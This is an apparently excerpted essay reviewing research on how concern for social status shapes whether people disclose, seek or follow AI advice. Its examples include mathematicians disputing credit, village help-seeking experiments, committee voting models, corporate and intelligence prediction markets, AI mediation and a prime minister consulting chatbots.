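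As AI use spreads, staying silent about it protects an author's reputation less. Suppose half of the authors who use AI disclose it, and authors who don't use it say nothing. If 20 percent of authors use AI, a reader who finds no statement should estimate an 11 percent chance that the author used it. If 80 percent use AI, the chance is 67 percent. Silent authors then get little credit for working without AI, so those who used it have less to lose by disclosing. Those who didn't use it have a new reason to say so, as De Bie advises them to do.

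The conflict that remains in mathematics is mostly about credit rather than accuracy, because a computer can check a proof line by line regardless of who wrote it. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the technical paper that solved a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős names only "OpenAI" as its author, although most publishers do not allow AI tools to be authors. A researcher at the company objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked its proof, arguing that the result was the work of the whole organisation. Quanta's November article adds that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

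Many mathematicians want credit to remain with people. According to the same Quanta article, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reserves credit for humans, and it has thousands of signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes the declaration's proposals as rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued their own declaration. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, links this second declaration to growing alarm over a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics.

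These statements concern more than status. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford admits sharing other mathematicians' fear for their jobs, and says that recent statements often confuse such worries with the purpose of mathematical research. Juhász thinks the field should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Others might reply that people understand less when they no longer have to find the proofs themselves, which would be a loss even if nobody cared about reputation.

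In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open mathematical problems, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. About 2,000 mathematicians signed an open letter opposing it, fearing, among other things, that AI companies would take the credit for talented students' work. About 2,000 people also applied to take part or to judge, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. A student who entered could therefore expect some in the profession to admire the decision and others to disapprove.

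Two senior mathematicians, Sergei Gukov and Terence Tao, then persuaded the organisers and some of the critics to talk. The new plan kept the AI but asked teams to find new proofs of old results, including some whose proofs are long and hard to understand. Some teams would spend two more months improving their work with mentors. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship as the talks began, and Anthropic and the organisers later agreed to end Anthropic's involvement. A trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao took over the support. Critics who objected to AI itself would have had no reason to accept this plan, but it largely addressed the complaint that companies would take the students' credit.

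## The cost of asking, and when AI makes it smaller

People can lose their colleagues' respect by using AI, but also by asking those colleagues for help. A new analyst who does not understand a spreadsheet can ask a colleague or a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer is good enough and nobody sees the question, the analyst gets help without embarrassment. In situations like this, wanting to protect their standing makes people more likely to use AI.

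*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people hesitate to ask for help. Someone who asks admits that they cannot solve a problem alone, and may look less competent. They also take up a colleague's time and may feel they owe something in return. Asking can also concede rank. A manager who keeps going to a subordinate for answers treats the subordinate as the senior of the two, at least on that subject.

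Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, surveyed 122 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka about how they get information on farming, health and financial products. Eighty-eight percent felt limited in how often they could approach someone, and for 64 percent of that group, the reason was that they did not want to look weak or uninformed. About 60 percent already knew everything relevant that the people they felt comfortable asking could tell them. But 70 percent thought that the best person they could ask, if they felt free to ask anyone, knew more.

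### An experiment in Indian villages

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,247 pairs of people in 70 other villages. One member of each pair, the seeker, had to guess which of two boxes held a prize worth 180 rupees on average, more than a day's wage. Seekers had between one and five clues, each correct 55 percent of the time. Within three days, they could visit the other member, the adviser, and swap their clues for another set, usually a larger one.

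Everyone had already taken a short reasoning test. In some villages, chance determined how many clues a seeker had, so asking for more revealed nothing about ability. In others, the number depended on the test score, so a seeker who asked had probably done badly. The researchers also told some advisers but not others the seeker's score, regardless of whether the seeker came to ask.

The main comparison covers 452 seekers with low scores and few clues. The table shows roughly what share of them asked, applying the estimated differences to the group in the top left:

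| What determined the number of clues | Score private | Adviser knew the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| Test score | 9.4% | 18.2% |

When asking suggested low ability, the share who asked fell by 11.5 percentage points, or 55 percent (p = 0.04). Seekers needed clues just as much and could get the same help either way, so doubt about the advice cannot explain the drop.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues distinguish two motives. Signalling is the wish not to lower the adviser's opinion. Shame is the discomfort of dealing with someone who thinks poorly of you, even if asking does not change what they think. In simplified form, their model is

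gain from asking = value of the advice + s × [P(able | asks) − P(able | does not ask)] + h × [P(able | asks) − ½]

Each P is the adviser's estimate of the chance that the seeker is able, and s and h are how much the seeker cares about signalling and shame, respectively. If the adviser already knows the score, asking cannot change the estimate, so the signalling term is zero and only shame remains. In villages where the number of clues was random, revealing the score reduced asking by 13.6 points, though this result is less certain (p = 0.08).

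That drop is larger than the first, but these advisers knew for certain that the seeker had scored badly. A request for clues is much weaker evidence of a low score. Where clues depended on a private score, 12.9 percent of low scorers and 7.9 percent of high scorers asked. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who received a request should have lowered their estimate of the chance that the seeker was a high scorer from 53 to 41 percent. After accounting for this, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that signalling matters about eight times as much as shame for the same change in the adviser's opinion. The ratio depends on the form they assumed for the model.

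People who were not friends or belonged to different castes knew less about each other's ability, and signalling mattered more between them. Shame mattered more among friends and members of the same caste. A private source of advice could therefore help with both problems, whereas getting to know colleagues better would mainly reduce signalling.

The result in the bottom right of the table does not fit the model. The advisers in that group knew that the seeker had a low score, so shame should have kept seekers from asking, yet asking almost recovered. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that when both people can see that help is needed, not asking looks proud. They proposed this after seeing the result, so the explanation needs a separate test.

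The stakes were also small. Having six clues instead of two raises the chance of a correct guess from 55 to about 59 percent, a gain worth about 8 rupees. The experiment shows that people will give up a small benefit to protect their image, but it doesn't show that they would give up advice about a serious illness.

### When asking makes people look able

People may exaggerate the risk that asking for advice will make them look incompetent. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer reported that people who ask for advice seem more competent than people who do not, especially when the task is hard and when the person judging them is the one they asked. Critics have challenged the data in some of Gino's other papers, so evidence from other researchers is especially useful.

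The Illinois News Bureau describes a paper co-written by Yihao Liu and Fan Xuan Chen that distinguishes asking to learn from asking someone else to solve the problem. Employees who asked to learn tended to get better performance ratings from their supervisors, while colleagues and supervisors tended to see those who wanted a ready solution as less competent. This does not show that asking raised anyone's rating, because good employees may ask better questions.

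The village experiment is consistent with this. Its model assumes that less able people need help more, which is usually true when the questions are basic. But asking a hard question can show ability, because a person may have to understand the problem well to think of it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues mention pupils who ask questions in class to show how much they know. People therefore risk the most status by asking basic questions, and a chatbot can answer many of those.

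### Taking the question to a machine

People who fear looking incompetent seem to prefer asking AI. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey of more than 400 employees in their first six months at an organisation. Those who most wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, while those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI. The survey did not vary these motives, so they may not have caused the difference in whom employees asked.

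Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang tested this more directly, as Vereckey reports in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*. They asked 965 people to imagine a problem such as heavy credit card debt, caused either by medical bills or by frivolous spending. Most people wanted to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. Participants generally rated human advisers as more competent, so those who switched to AI did not do so because they thought its advice was better.

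In another of these experiments, people described a real financial or technical problem that embarrassed them, and earned more for revealing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33 percent of the time when writing to a human and 15 percent when writing to an AI.

Shoppers show a similar pattern. In an experiment described by Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, people imagined choosing between an online pharmacy with a human pharmacist and one with a chatbot. More than 80 percent preferred the chatbot when buying diarrhoea medicine. For hay fever medicine, 9 percent did, according to Briefly's *Customers prefer robots over humans when it comes to embarrassing purchases*.

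A chatbot does not always feel private, though. Worcester State University's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* describes a study in which people with sensitive questions, such as those about sexually transmitted diseases, preferred a search engine to an AI chatbot because they feared judgment. The two results are compatible if people feel more judged when asking a chatbot than when using a search engine, but less judged than when asking a pharmacist. According to So, AI also loses its advantage if users expect a human to read what they wrote.

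These experiments mostly concern embarrassing topics such as shopping habits, and admitting to those is different from admitting that one does not understand one's own job. At work, other motives seem stronger. Chow and colleagues asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, then rate how much they would seek and use a colleague's feedback. Imagining AI use lowered the rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.41 points for brainstorming. In their comments, participants mostly explained that they needed less help. NBC San Diego reports a Microsoft survey in which 17 percent of people who turned to AI more than to a colleague gave "fear of human judgment" as a reason. The true share could be higher, since people may not want to admit this fear.

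*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that unrequested help from AI can threaten people's self-image and make them less willing to adopt it. Privacy would not remove that threat, because it concerns how people see themselves.

### When AI makes it harder to ask a person

Easy access to AI can make it more embarrassing to ask a colleague. Chandrasekhar and colleagues make this point about information in general, arguing that if anyone could have looked up the answer, a person who still has to ask looks less able or less willing to learn.

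Suppose half of a team is skilled. Before the team has AI, 40 percent of skilled members and 60 percent of unskilled ones ask a colleague a basic question in a given month. By Bayes' rule, there is a 40 percent chance that someone who asks is skilled. With AI, only 5 percent of the skilled and 20 percent of the unskilled still ask, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The chance could rise instead if AI answered all the basic questions, because colleagues would then hear only the hard ones.

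Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) reports a Use.ai survey of 10,417 workers, 56 percent of whom felt that AI had made it riskier to admit not knowing something. The figure was 71 percent among workers under 30 and 44 percent among those aged 45 or over. About half said that managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI first, and 37 percent said they had pretended to know something in the previous six months. The survey cannot show how much of that pretence is due to AI, since people also bluffed before chatbots existed.

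This matters most for questions that AI answers badly, such as why a team abandoned a plan two years ago. A newcomer may be too embarrassed to ask a colleague and too inexperienced to notice that the AI's answer is wrong.

Letting colleagues see the AI conversation might help. In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, people were 0.31 points less willing to seek a colleague's help when they had used AI privately than when they had used it in a shared workspace. Some explained that colleagues could see there what they had already tried. This seems to conflict with the finding that freelancers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see how much they used it. But Chow and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used AI and did not distrust it, and more than 70 percent worked for organisations that encouraged its use, so they had less reason to worry about being seen using it.

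### Changing one's mind in a conversation with AI

Taking advice can also mean admitting a mistake, which may be easier in front of a machine. Believers in conspiracy theories are a useful test because many have defended their views for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, even among people with deeply entrenched views, and the effect remained two months later.

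Conceding to a machine might be less humiliating than conceding to a person who will remember winning. But Costello and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that earlier attempts at correction were too shallow and impersonal. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, so sceptics struggle to answer their points.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Beliefs changed in both groups, Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. In *Just the facts*, an experiment that tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, the effect also persisted through most of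 the changes. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the facts the model presents.

These experiments do not support the idea that people yield more readily to a machine because they lose less face. If that were so, people who thought they were talking to a human should have held on to their beliefs more firmly, and they did not. But the experiments do not rule the idea out. The supposed human was a stranger in a text conversation, whose opinion hardly mattered to the participants' standing. People may also have trusted a human expert more than an AI, which could have hidden a small effect of losing less face with the AI.

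The results show that good evidence heard in private can change some strongly held beliefs, but not whether people would admit the change to friends who share the belief. Researchers could test this by telling participants that either nobody or a named friend will see their final answer, and by having either an AI or someone they know present the evidence.

### Refusing a person and refusing a machine

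A person who rejects a doctor's recommendation may worry that the doctor will take it as an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) takes its title from this fear that refusing advice will signal distrust of the adviser. The fear should be strongest when the adviser has just admitted a conflict of interest, because the refusal then has an obvious and insulting explanation, which is that the person thinks the advice is biased.

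In one experiment, 253 ferry passengers who had completed a short survey could take $5 in cash or enter a lottery worth $4.72 on average. Without advice, 8 percent chose the lottery. When the man running the survey recommended it, 20 percent did. When he admitted before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, although passengers in this group trusted him less.

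The explanation for this behaviour is less certain. Passengers who heard about the bonus reported only slightly more insinuation anxiety, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.072). Hearing about the bonus raised the share of women choosing the lottery from 15 to 47 percent but had no clear effect on men. Some passengers may have wanted to help the man earn his bonus.

In another of their experiments, 785 people imagined a doctor recommending a procedure from which the doctor would profit. Their trust in the doctor was similarly low whether the doctor told them about this conflict of interest or they read about it on a sheet from the receptionist. But those who got the sheet worried somewhat less about giving offence and were less willing to follow the advice (2.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.14). People seem to find it easier to refuse when the adviser has less reason to take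 the refusal personally.

An AI system has no feelings to hurt, so people should find its advice easier still to refuse. *Trust is a two way street* reports that people follow advice more readily from someone who has first shown trust in them, partly because they want to return the favour. AI may not create this social pressure either. Neither paper tested AI, so these are inferences.

The threshold rule from the Upwork experiment can include this pressure. If ρ is the cost of offending the adviser, a person should switch to the adviser's answer when

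p ≤ κ − λ + ρ

Suppose a colleague and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time (κ = 0.80). A person loses 0.20 in status by following the colleague (λ = 0.20) and 0.25 by refusing, so they follow the colleague if their confidence in their own answer, p, is below 0.85. They lose only 0.05 by following the AI in private (λ = 0.05) and nothing by refusing, so they follow the AI only if p is below 0.75. Someone who is 78 percent sure of their own answer will therefore follow the colleague and reject the AI, even though they know both are equally accurate and would lose less status by following the AI than by following the colleague.

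An employer who saw only these two decisions might conclude that the employee distrusts AI. Concern about giving offence probably explains little of the algorithm aversion found in laboratories, where advisers are usually anonymous and absent. It could matter more in a clinic or an office, where refusing an AI's recommendation can also offend a person, such as the manager who chose the system.

Freedom to refuse advice is useful when the advice is bad, as it may be when a doctor earns a fee for recommending a treatment. But it also makes good advice easier to ignore. A patient who would have accepted a recommendation from a doctor in person can close the chatbot's window and do nothing.

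## AI advice in committees, organisations and governments

A committee can fail to act on good AI advice even if every member would follow it when deciding alone. Whoever brings the advice to the meeting risks looking less able or less independent, while the whole committee shares the gain from a better decision.

### A committee of five

Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contractor will finish a bridge on time. Each is right 65 percent of the time, an AI system is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All five have seen the AI's answer, and each can vote with it or follow their own judgment.

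If nobody votes with the AI, the majority is right 76.5 percent of the time. Now suppose one member does. When the AI is right, the committee needs only two correct votes from the other four members, and it gets them 87.4 percent of the time. When the AI is wrong, the committee needs three, and it gets them 56.3 percent of the time. The chance of a correct decision is therefore

0.85 × 0.874 + 0.15 × 0.563 = 0.827

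The same method gives the other figures in the table, which also covers an AI that is right 95 percent of the time.

| Members voting with the AI | Majority right, AI at 85% | Majority right, AI at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| One | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| Two | 85.5% | 92.3% |
| Three or more | 85.0% | 95.0% |

When the AI is right 85 percent of the time, most of the loss in accuracy comes from nobody voicing its answer. The first vote for that answer raises the group's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and the second raises it by 2.8. Full deference adds nothing further, because three votes are a majority and what the other members know no longer affects the result. The best possible rule would be to follow the AI unless at least four of the five members disagree with it, and it would still be right only 86.8 percent of the time.

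The more accurate the AI is, the more committee members must vote with it for the committee to match its accuracy. When the AI is 95 percent accurate, a committee in which one member votes with it is still 9 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

A status cost can stop someone from following AI advice on a committee even if it would not stop them when deciding alone. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1,000 to a member. If that member decides alone, following the AI raises the chance of being right from 65 to 85 percent, which is worth $200. On the committee, being the first to vote with the AI is worth only $62, because the other members' votes also affect the outcome. A member who expects to lose $100 worth of standing by following the AI would therefore follow it when deciding alone but not on the committee.

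Shared norms make this worse. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time and each member independently has a 50 percent chance of voting with it, the committee is right 84.5 percent of the time. If all five members follow the same norm, which is equally likely to require voting with the AI or to forbid it, the committee is right only 80.7 percent of the time. Members are equally likely to follow the AI on average in both cases, but under the shared norm there is a 50 percent chance that none of them do.

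Real committees talk before they vote, so one member who mentions the AI's answer may persuade others. Members also tend to read the same briefings and make the same mistakes, so each extra opinion helps less than the example assumes.

Some members may consult the AI privately and present its answer as their own. If all five do so, the committee is right 85 percent of the time, which is better than ignoring the AI. But an outsider who had no prior view and mistakes the unanimous vote for five independent judgments will estimate a 96 percent chance that it is right.

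### Corporate prediction markets

Organisations neglected accurate forecasts long before they had chatbots. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 suggests a chance of about 60 percent. Anyone who knows the price is wrong can profit by trading. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, write that companies hoped such markets would reveal information that employees withhold because they fear being punished for bad news.

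Their paper examines prediction markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Google invited all its employees to bet on matters such as whether a product would launch on time. Ford's markets forecast weekly sales of six models over 13 weeks, and their mean squared error was about 25 percent lower than that of the company's own expert. The comparison covered only 78 forecasts, so the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

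At Google, the markets' mean squared error was 27 percent lower than that of forecasts based on ranges that product managers and other experts helped set. At Koch, it was 8 to 9 percent lower. These two results are statistically stronger, but people may put less effort into helping set up a betting question than a professional forecaster puts into a sales forecast.

Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) announced the published version of the study. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Robin Hanson replied that whether the markets worked depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them.

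*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) summarises Robin Hanson's argument that prediction markets are too disruptive politically, because they expose hypocrisy and take away excuses. A manager who misses a June deadline can normally blame bad luck, but that is harder if a market in March put the chance of meeting it at 10 percent. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that many people find it improper for low-status traders to set prices that compete with the judgment of prestigious professionals.

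If Hanson is right, a forecast can lower people's status even if they never ask for it or follow it. A manager loses standing when everyone can see that the forecast contradicts what the manager said, much as a tennis umpire does when a screen shows that a call was wrong.

The best evidence for this comes from four unnamed companies that Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe. In each, senior management shut down or limited an internal prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects later became a widely known debacle.

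Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest three reasons. Executives who expect to perform poorly may prefer a vaguer measure of their performance. They may already have known about the problems and not wanted to discourage staff. Or the forecast may have counted as inside information, which would have forced the company to restrict employees' share trading or warn investors early. Only the first reason resembles Hanson's account, and even then an executive might be protecting a bonus rather than a reputation.

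At Google, an embarrassing forecast instead led management to change its plan. The company had failed for six quarters to hire an executive for an important new project, and traders had kept betting that it would fail again. A senior executive told a company-wide meeting that he was shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and described changes to the plan. Google met the goal that quarter. Estimating how often embarrassment closes a market would require counting the markets that forecast trouble and stayed open, as well as the four that closed.

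There are also more mundane explanations. Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Yagudin and colleagues point to the work of running a market and the difficulty of writing precise questions that are useful for a decision. They also suggest that even a 20 percent improvement in decisions might be too small to notice. The figures from Ford make this plausible, since a 25 percent lower squared error means the typical miss is only about 13 percent smaller.

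Some prediction markets were not very good. Ford ran another set to predict which new car features would appeal to focus groups, and traders badly overestimated features that had only lukewarm support among employees. The average participant at Ford made 10 trades, compared with 48 at Google and 220 at Koch. Anthony Aguirre of the forecasting website Metaculus told Slate Star Codex that most companies have no crowd to draw on, and that decision-makers want to know what will happen rather than hear odds of 60 to 40.

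Secrecy is another obstacle. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said the questions the company most wanted answered were often too sensitive. If employees bet on a planned acquisition, for example, anyone who sees the price may become an insider under securities law.

Google opened its second internal prediction market in 2020. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives paid it much attention. Thin trading was not the problem, since the market attracted more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. Nobody had shut it down for embarrassing a manager either. Its most popular use was guessing when staff would have to return to the office. Executives probably ignored it because it gave them little information they needed.

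If embarrassment is the main problem, markets on outside events should also last longer than markets on managers' own deadlines. Koch's markets dealt almost entirely with outside events such as commodity prices and elections. They had been running for nearly five years when Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied them, and 57 of the 58 people invited had taken part. Google's first market, which covered deadlines, had closed. This fits Hanson's claim, but the companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

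Embarrassment therefore seems to have ended or restricted some prediction markets, but low value and the loss of their champions are enough to explain what happened to many others. Yagudin and colleagues are much surer that companies fail to adopt prediction markets than of why. Hanson was also cautious. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records that it was unclear why most organisations were reluctant, and that he suggested people in power may resist because markets change beliefs about who knows what.

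In *Fail Faster*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that as long as few firms use prediction markets, a manager who proposes one for a project implies that people are not telling the truth about it through the usual channels. If most firms used them, a manager who refused one would seem to be hiding something. If he is right, proposing a market harms a manager's status partly because markets are rare, and the same could be true of asking an AI system to assess one's own project.

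### Crowd forecasting in US intelligence

In 2003 the US government dropped a plan for prediction markets on events in the Middle East. Hanson, who worked on the plan, recalls that one of the main complaints was that intelligence analysts were the proper authorities on such matters. Many people also objected on moral grounds to the idea of profiting from terrorist attacks.

American intelligence agencies later ran two large forecasting programmes with less publicity. The first, from 2010 to 2020, was a prediction market on their classified network. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who competed for points, not money. The second, from 2010 to 2015, was a competition to find the best way of combining probabilities that volunteers stated directly. The winning team trained its forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to the best of them.

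Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, and that the second programme was more accurate than the market. Yet one official estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. None of the officials interviewed knew of a report that had used the second programme's forecasts.

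To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers under five obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Lack of interest among decision-makers | 56% |
| Too little awareness of the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
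| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Most of the answers under the heading "bureaucratic politics" described practical obstacles rather than status costs. Analysts gained nothing by citing the forecasts, and no office was responsible for the programmes. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then gave it back to the research agency that had helped to launch it. That agency's job was to develop new methods, not to run them, and the funding ran out in 2020.

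A few of the remarks concern social status. One interviewee said the market challenged status hierarchies because it gave everyone's view the same weight. Another understood why mid-level officials would be nervous about a system that recorded their mistakes. A third said analysts often fear being second-guessed.

Concern about status may also lie behind answers in other categories. One former analyst, whose answer was counted as doubt about accuracy, had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job, which is a judgment of their standing as much as of their forecasts. The 60 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people blamed status, and it could be too high or too low as a measure of that.

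The percentages are also rough for other reasons. Samotin and colleagues counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of the three researchers thought it relevant. Their main question was how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, so people may have named obstacles they knew how to fix. Few officials will volunteer that they ignored a good forecast to protect their reputation.

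Officials can have good reason to be uninterested in a forecast, because it may not change their decision. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Suppose that sending a shipment by a safer route costs $1 million and losing it would cost $20 million. The safer route is worth paying for whenever the chance of loss is above 5 percent, so officials lose nothing by ignoring a better forecast that raises the estimate from 20 to 40 percent. A forecast that lowers it to 3 percent would save them $400,000 on average, because the ordinary route would then have an expected loss of only $600,000.

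Only two interviewees mentioned lack of transparency, although neither programme explained the reasoning behind its numbers. This is weak evidence against the idea that officials will reject AI mainly because they cannot see how it works. But Samotin and colleagues point out that interviewees might have formed stronger views if they had used the programmes more. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted a description of the method.

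Many interviewees thought that the programmes needed a senior official to champion them. One said that anything can be done in a bureaucracy with that support. If so, analysts' private doubts about accuracy cannot have been the whole problem. A senior official's backing would give analysts a reason to cite a forecast and some protection from blame if it turned out to be wrong, but it would not make the forecast more accurate.

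### AI mediators and joint decisions

AI systems can help a group find a position its members share. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a system trained to do this, called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political question. The AI drafts statements meant to express what the members have in common, then revises them after the members criticise them.

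The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after sharing opinions alone.

One possible reason is that no member of the group wrote the AI's statement, so people can endorse it without conceding anything to a rival. But better drafting by the AI would produce the same results. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show every group the same statement but tell some that it came from the AI, some that it came from an outside mediator and some that it came from a group member. If people endorsed it less when they were told a fellow member wrote it, even though they rated it as equally clear and fair, loss of face would be the likelier explanation.

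People can also agree with a statement without acting on it. The participants were deliberating in an experiment and had no budget to divide or law to pass. Members of a real council may have promised their voters or party not to compromise, and may publicly reject a statement they privately find fair.

Researchers have proposed other uses of language models in group decisions, such as representing individuals' judgments or guiding public discussion. An essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website notes that, despite much speculation, relatively few studies had tested how well such tools work.

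*Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) provides more direct evidence that deciding together makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In five studies, consumers chose between a human and an algorithm as the source of a recommendation. They were less averse to the algorithm when choosing with someone else than when choosing alone. A stronger desire for a neutral source in joint decisions statistically accounted for the difference. People were also more likely to use the algorithm when the two partners had different goals.

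If one member of a couple wants a holiday with museums and the other wants beaches, a travel agent may seem to take one side, and whoever loses the argument has lost it to a person. An algorithm seems impartial. The result suggests that groups may accept AI advice most easily where their members disagree, which is also where they most need help.

Unlike committee members, couples and other consumers choosing together usually have no rank to defend and no audience. Ulqinaku and colleagues explain their result by a wish for neutrality, which people can have without wanting to save face. In a company, an algorithm may not seem neutral, for example if the finance director picked the model and supplied its data.

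### AI forecasters

Dan Schwarz, who created Google's second prediction market and later worked at Metaculus, argues in Asterisk (2026) that AI systems may get people to use forecasts where prediction markets did not. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but Schwarz says they have had minimal institutional impact. Meanwhile, huge numbers of people ask chatbots questions whose answers contain forecasts, such as whether a tariff will survive in court or what could go wrong with a business plan.

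Schwarz expects readers to prefer a chatbot's answer to a market's price, even if the answer is less accurate, because the chatbot also gives reasons and history, answers follow-up questions and can discuss what to do. These features would address several of officials' complaints about crowd forecasts. Schwarz now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he was also well placed to see why the earlier tools went unused.

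His survey of public markets gives another mundane reason why people neglect them. He sorted several thousand markets from the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket by potential use. Among those that could help people interpret the news, 85 percent of the money was on US interest rates, which professional economists and financial markets already forecast. Ignoring a forecast that repeats what one already knows is not a mistake. Markets on neglected subjects were often poor. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3 percent chance of German COVID cases reaching a level that they later exceeded.

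*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with few concrete gains. If so, better AI forecasts will not change many decisions either, unless they answer questions that decisions depend on.

Chatbots also differ from prediction markets in who sees the answer. Everyone who can log in to a market sees its price, so others can tell when it conflicts with what a manager has said. A manager who asks a chatbot whether a project will be late can read the answer alone, which removes the embarrassment but also lets the manager hide the answer. The committee example, in which five directors have each read the same warning and none mentions it, suggests how this could go wrong.

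Widespread use of AI forecasts shows that people want them, but public figures on user numbers and accuracy cannot show whether organisations act on the forecasts. To find that out, a researcher would have to record what a board intended before it saw a forecast, what it decided afterwards and how the matter turned out.

### Political leaders who consult AI

Political leaders have the largest audience. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used chatbots for a second opinion. The Guardian described the reaction in *‘We didn’t vote for ChatGPT’* (2025). An editorial in the newspaper Aftonbladet accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it. Others worried about sensitive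 information, but his spokesman said none of it went into the chatbots.

The objection about overconfidence concerns accuracy, the one about leaks concerns security, and the complaint that nobody voted for ChatGPT concerns accountability. The editorial's ridicule comes closest to a status cost, because it could lower readers' opinion of Kristersson whether or not the chatbot gave him good advice.

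It is legitimate to demand accountability even when the AI is right. Citizens are entitled to hear the reasons for a decision, to question the person who made it and to remove that person at the next election, but they cannot vote out a chatbot. A prime minister who follows an AI's advice without being able to explain it gives citizens less than they are owed. But a prime minister who asks an AI for counterarguments, weighs them and then defends the decision in parliament is no less accountable than one who asked a civil servant.

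The intelligence programmes show that people can also worry about advice that would make them more accountable. The officials whom one interviewee described as apprehensive would have been easier to hold to account, because the forecasts would have left a record of the officials' errors. When people reject AI advice in the name of accountability, it helps to ask whether the advice would make it harder or easier to find out who was wrong.

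An experiment on voters could separate the status a leader loses by consulting AI from the legitimate demand for accountability. Each participant would read about a leader who consulted an AI system, an equally accurate civil servant, or nobody. The leader would make the same decision, give the same reasons and take full responsibility in every version. Participants would rate the leader's competence, the quality of the advice, and how far they could hold the leader responsible. If participants who gave the same ratings for advice and responsibility still rated the leader who consulted AI as less competent, the difference would be a competence penalty.

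The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians in the study by Yang and colleagues rated a physician who used AI only to check a decision above one who relied on AI, but below one who used no AI. The second opinion Kristersson described is closer to checking than to relying. Voters may be more forgiving than clinicians because they choose leaders for their values as well as their skill. They may also be less forgiving, because many already want the leader to fail.

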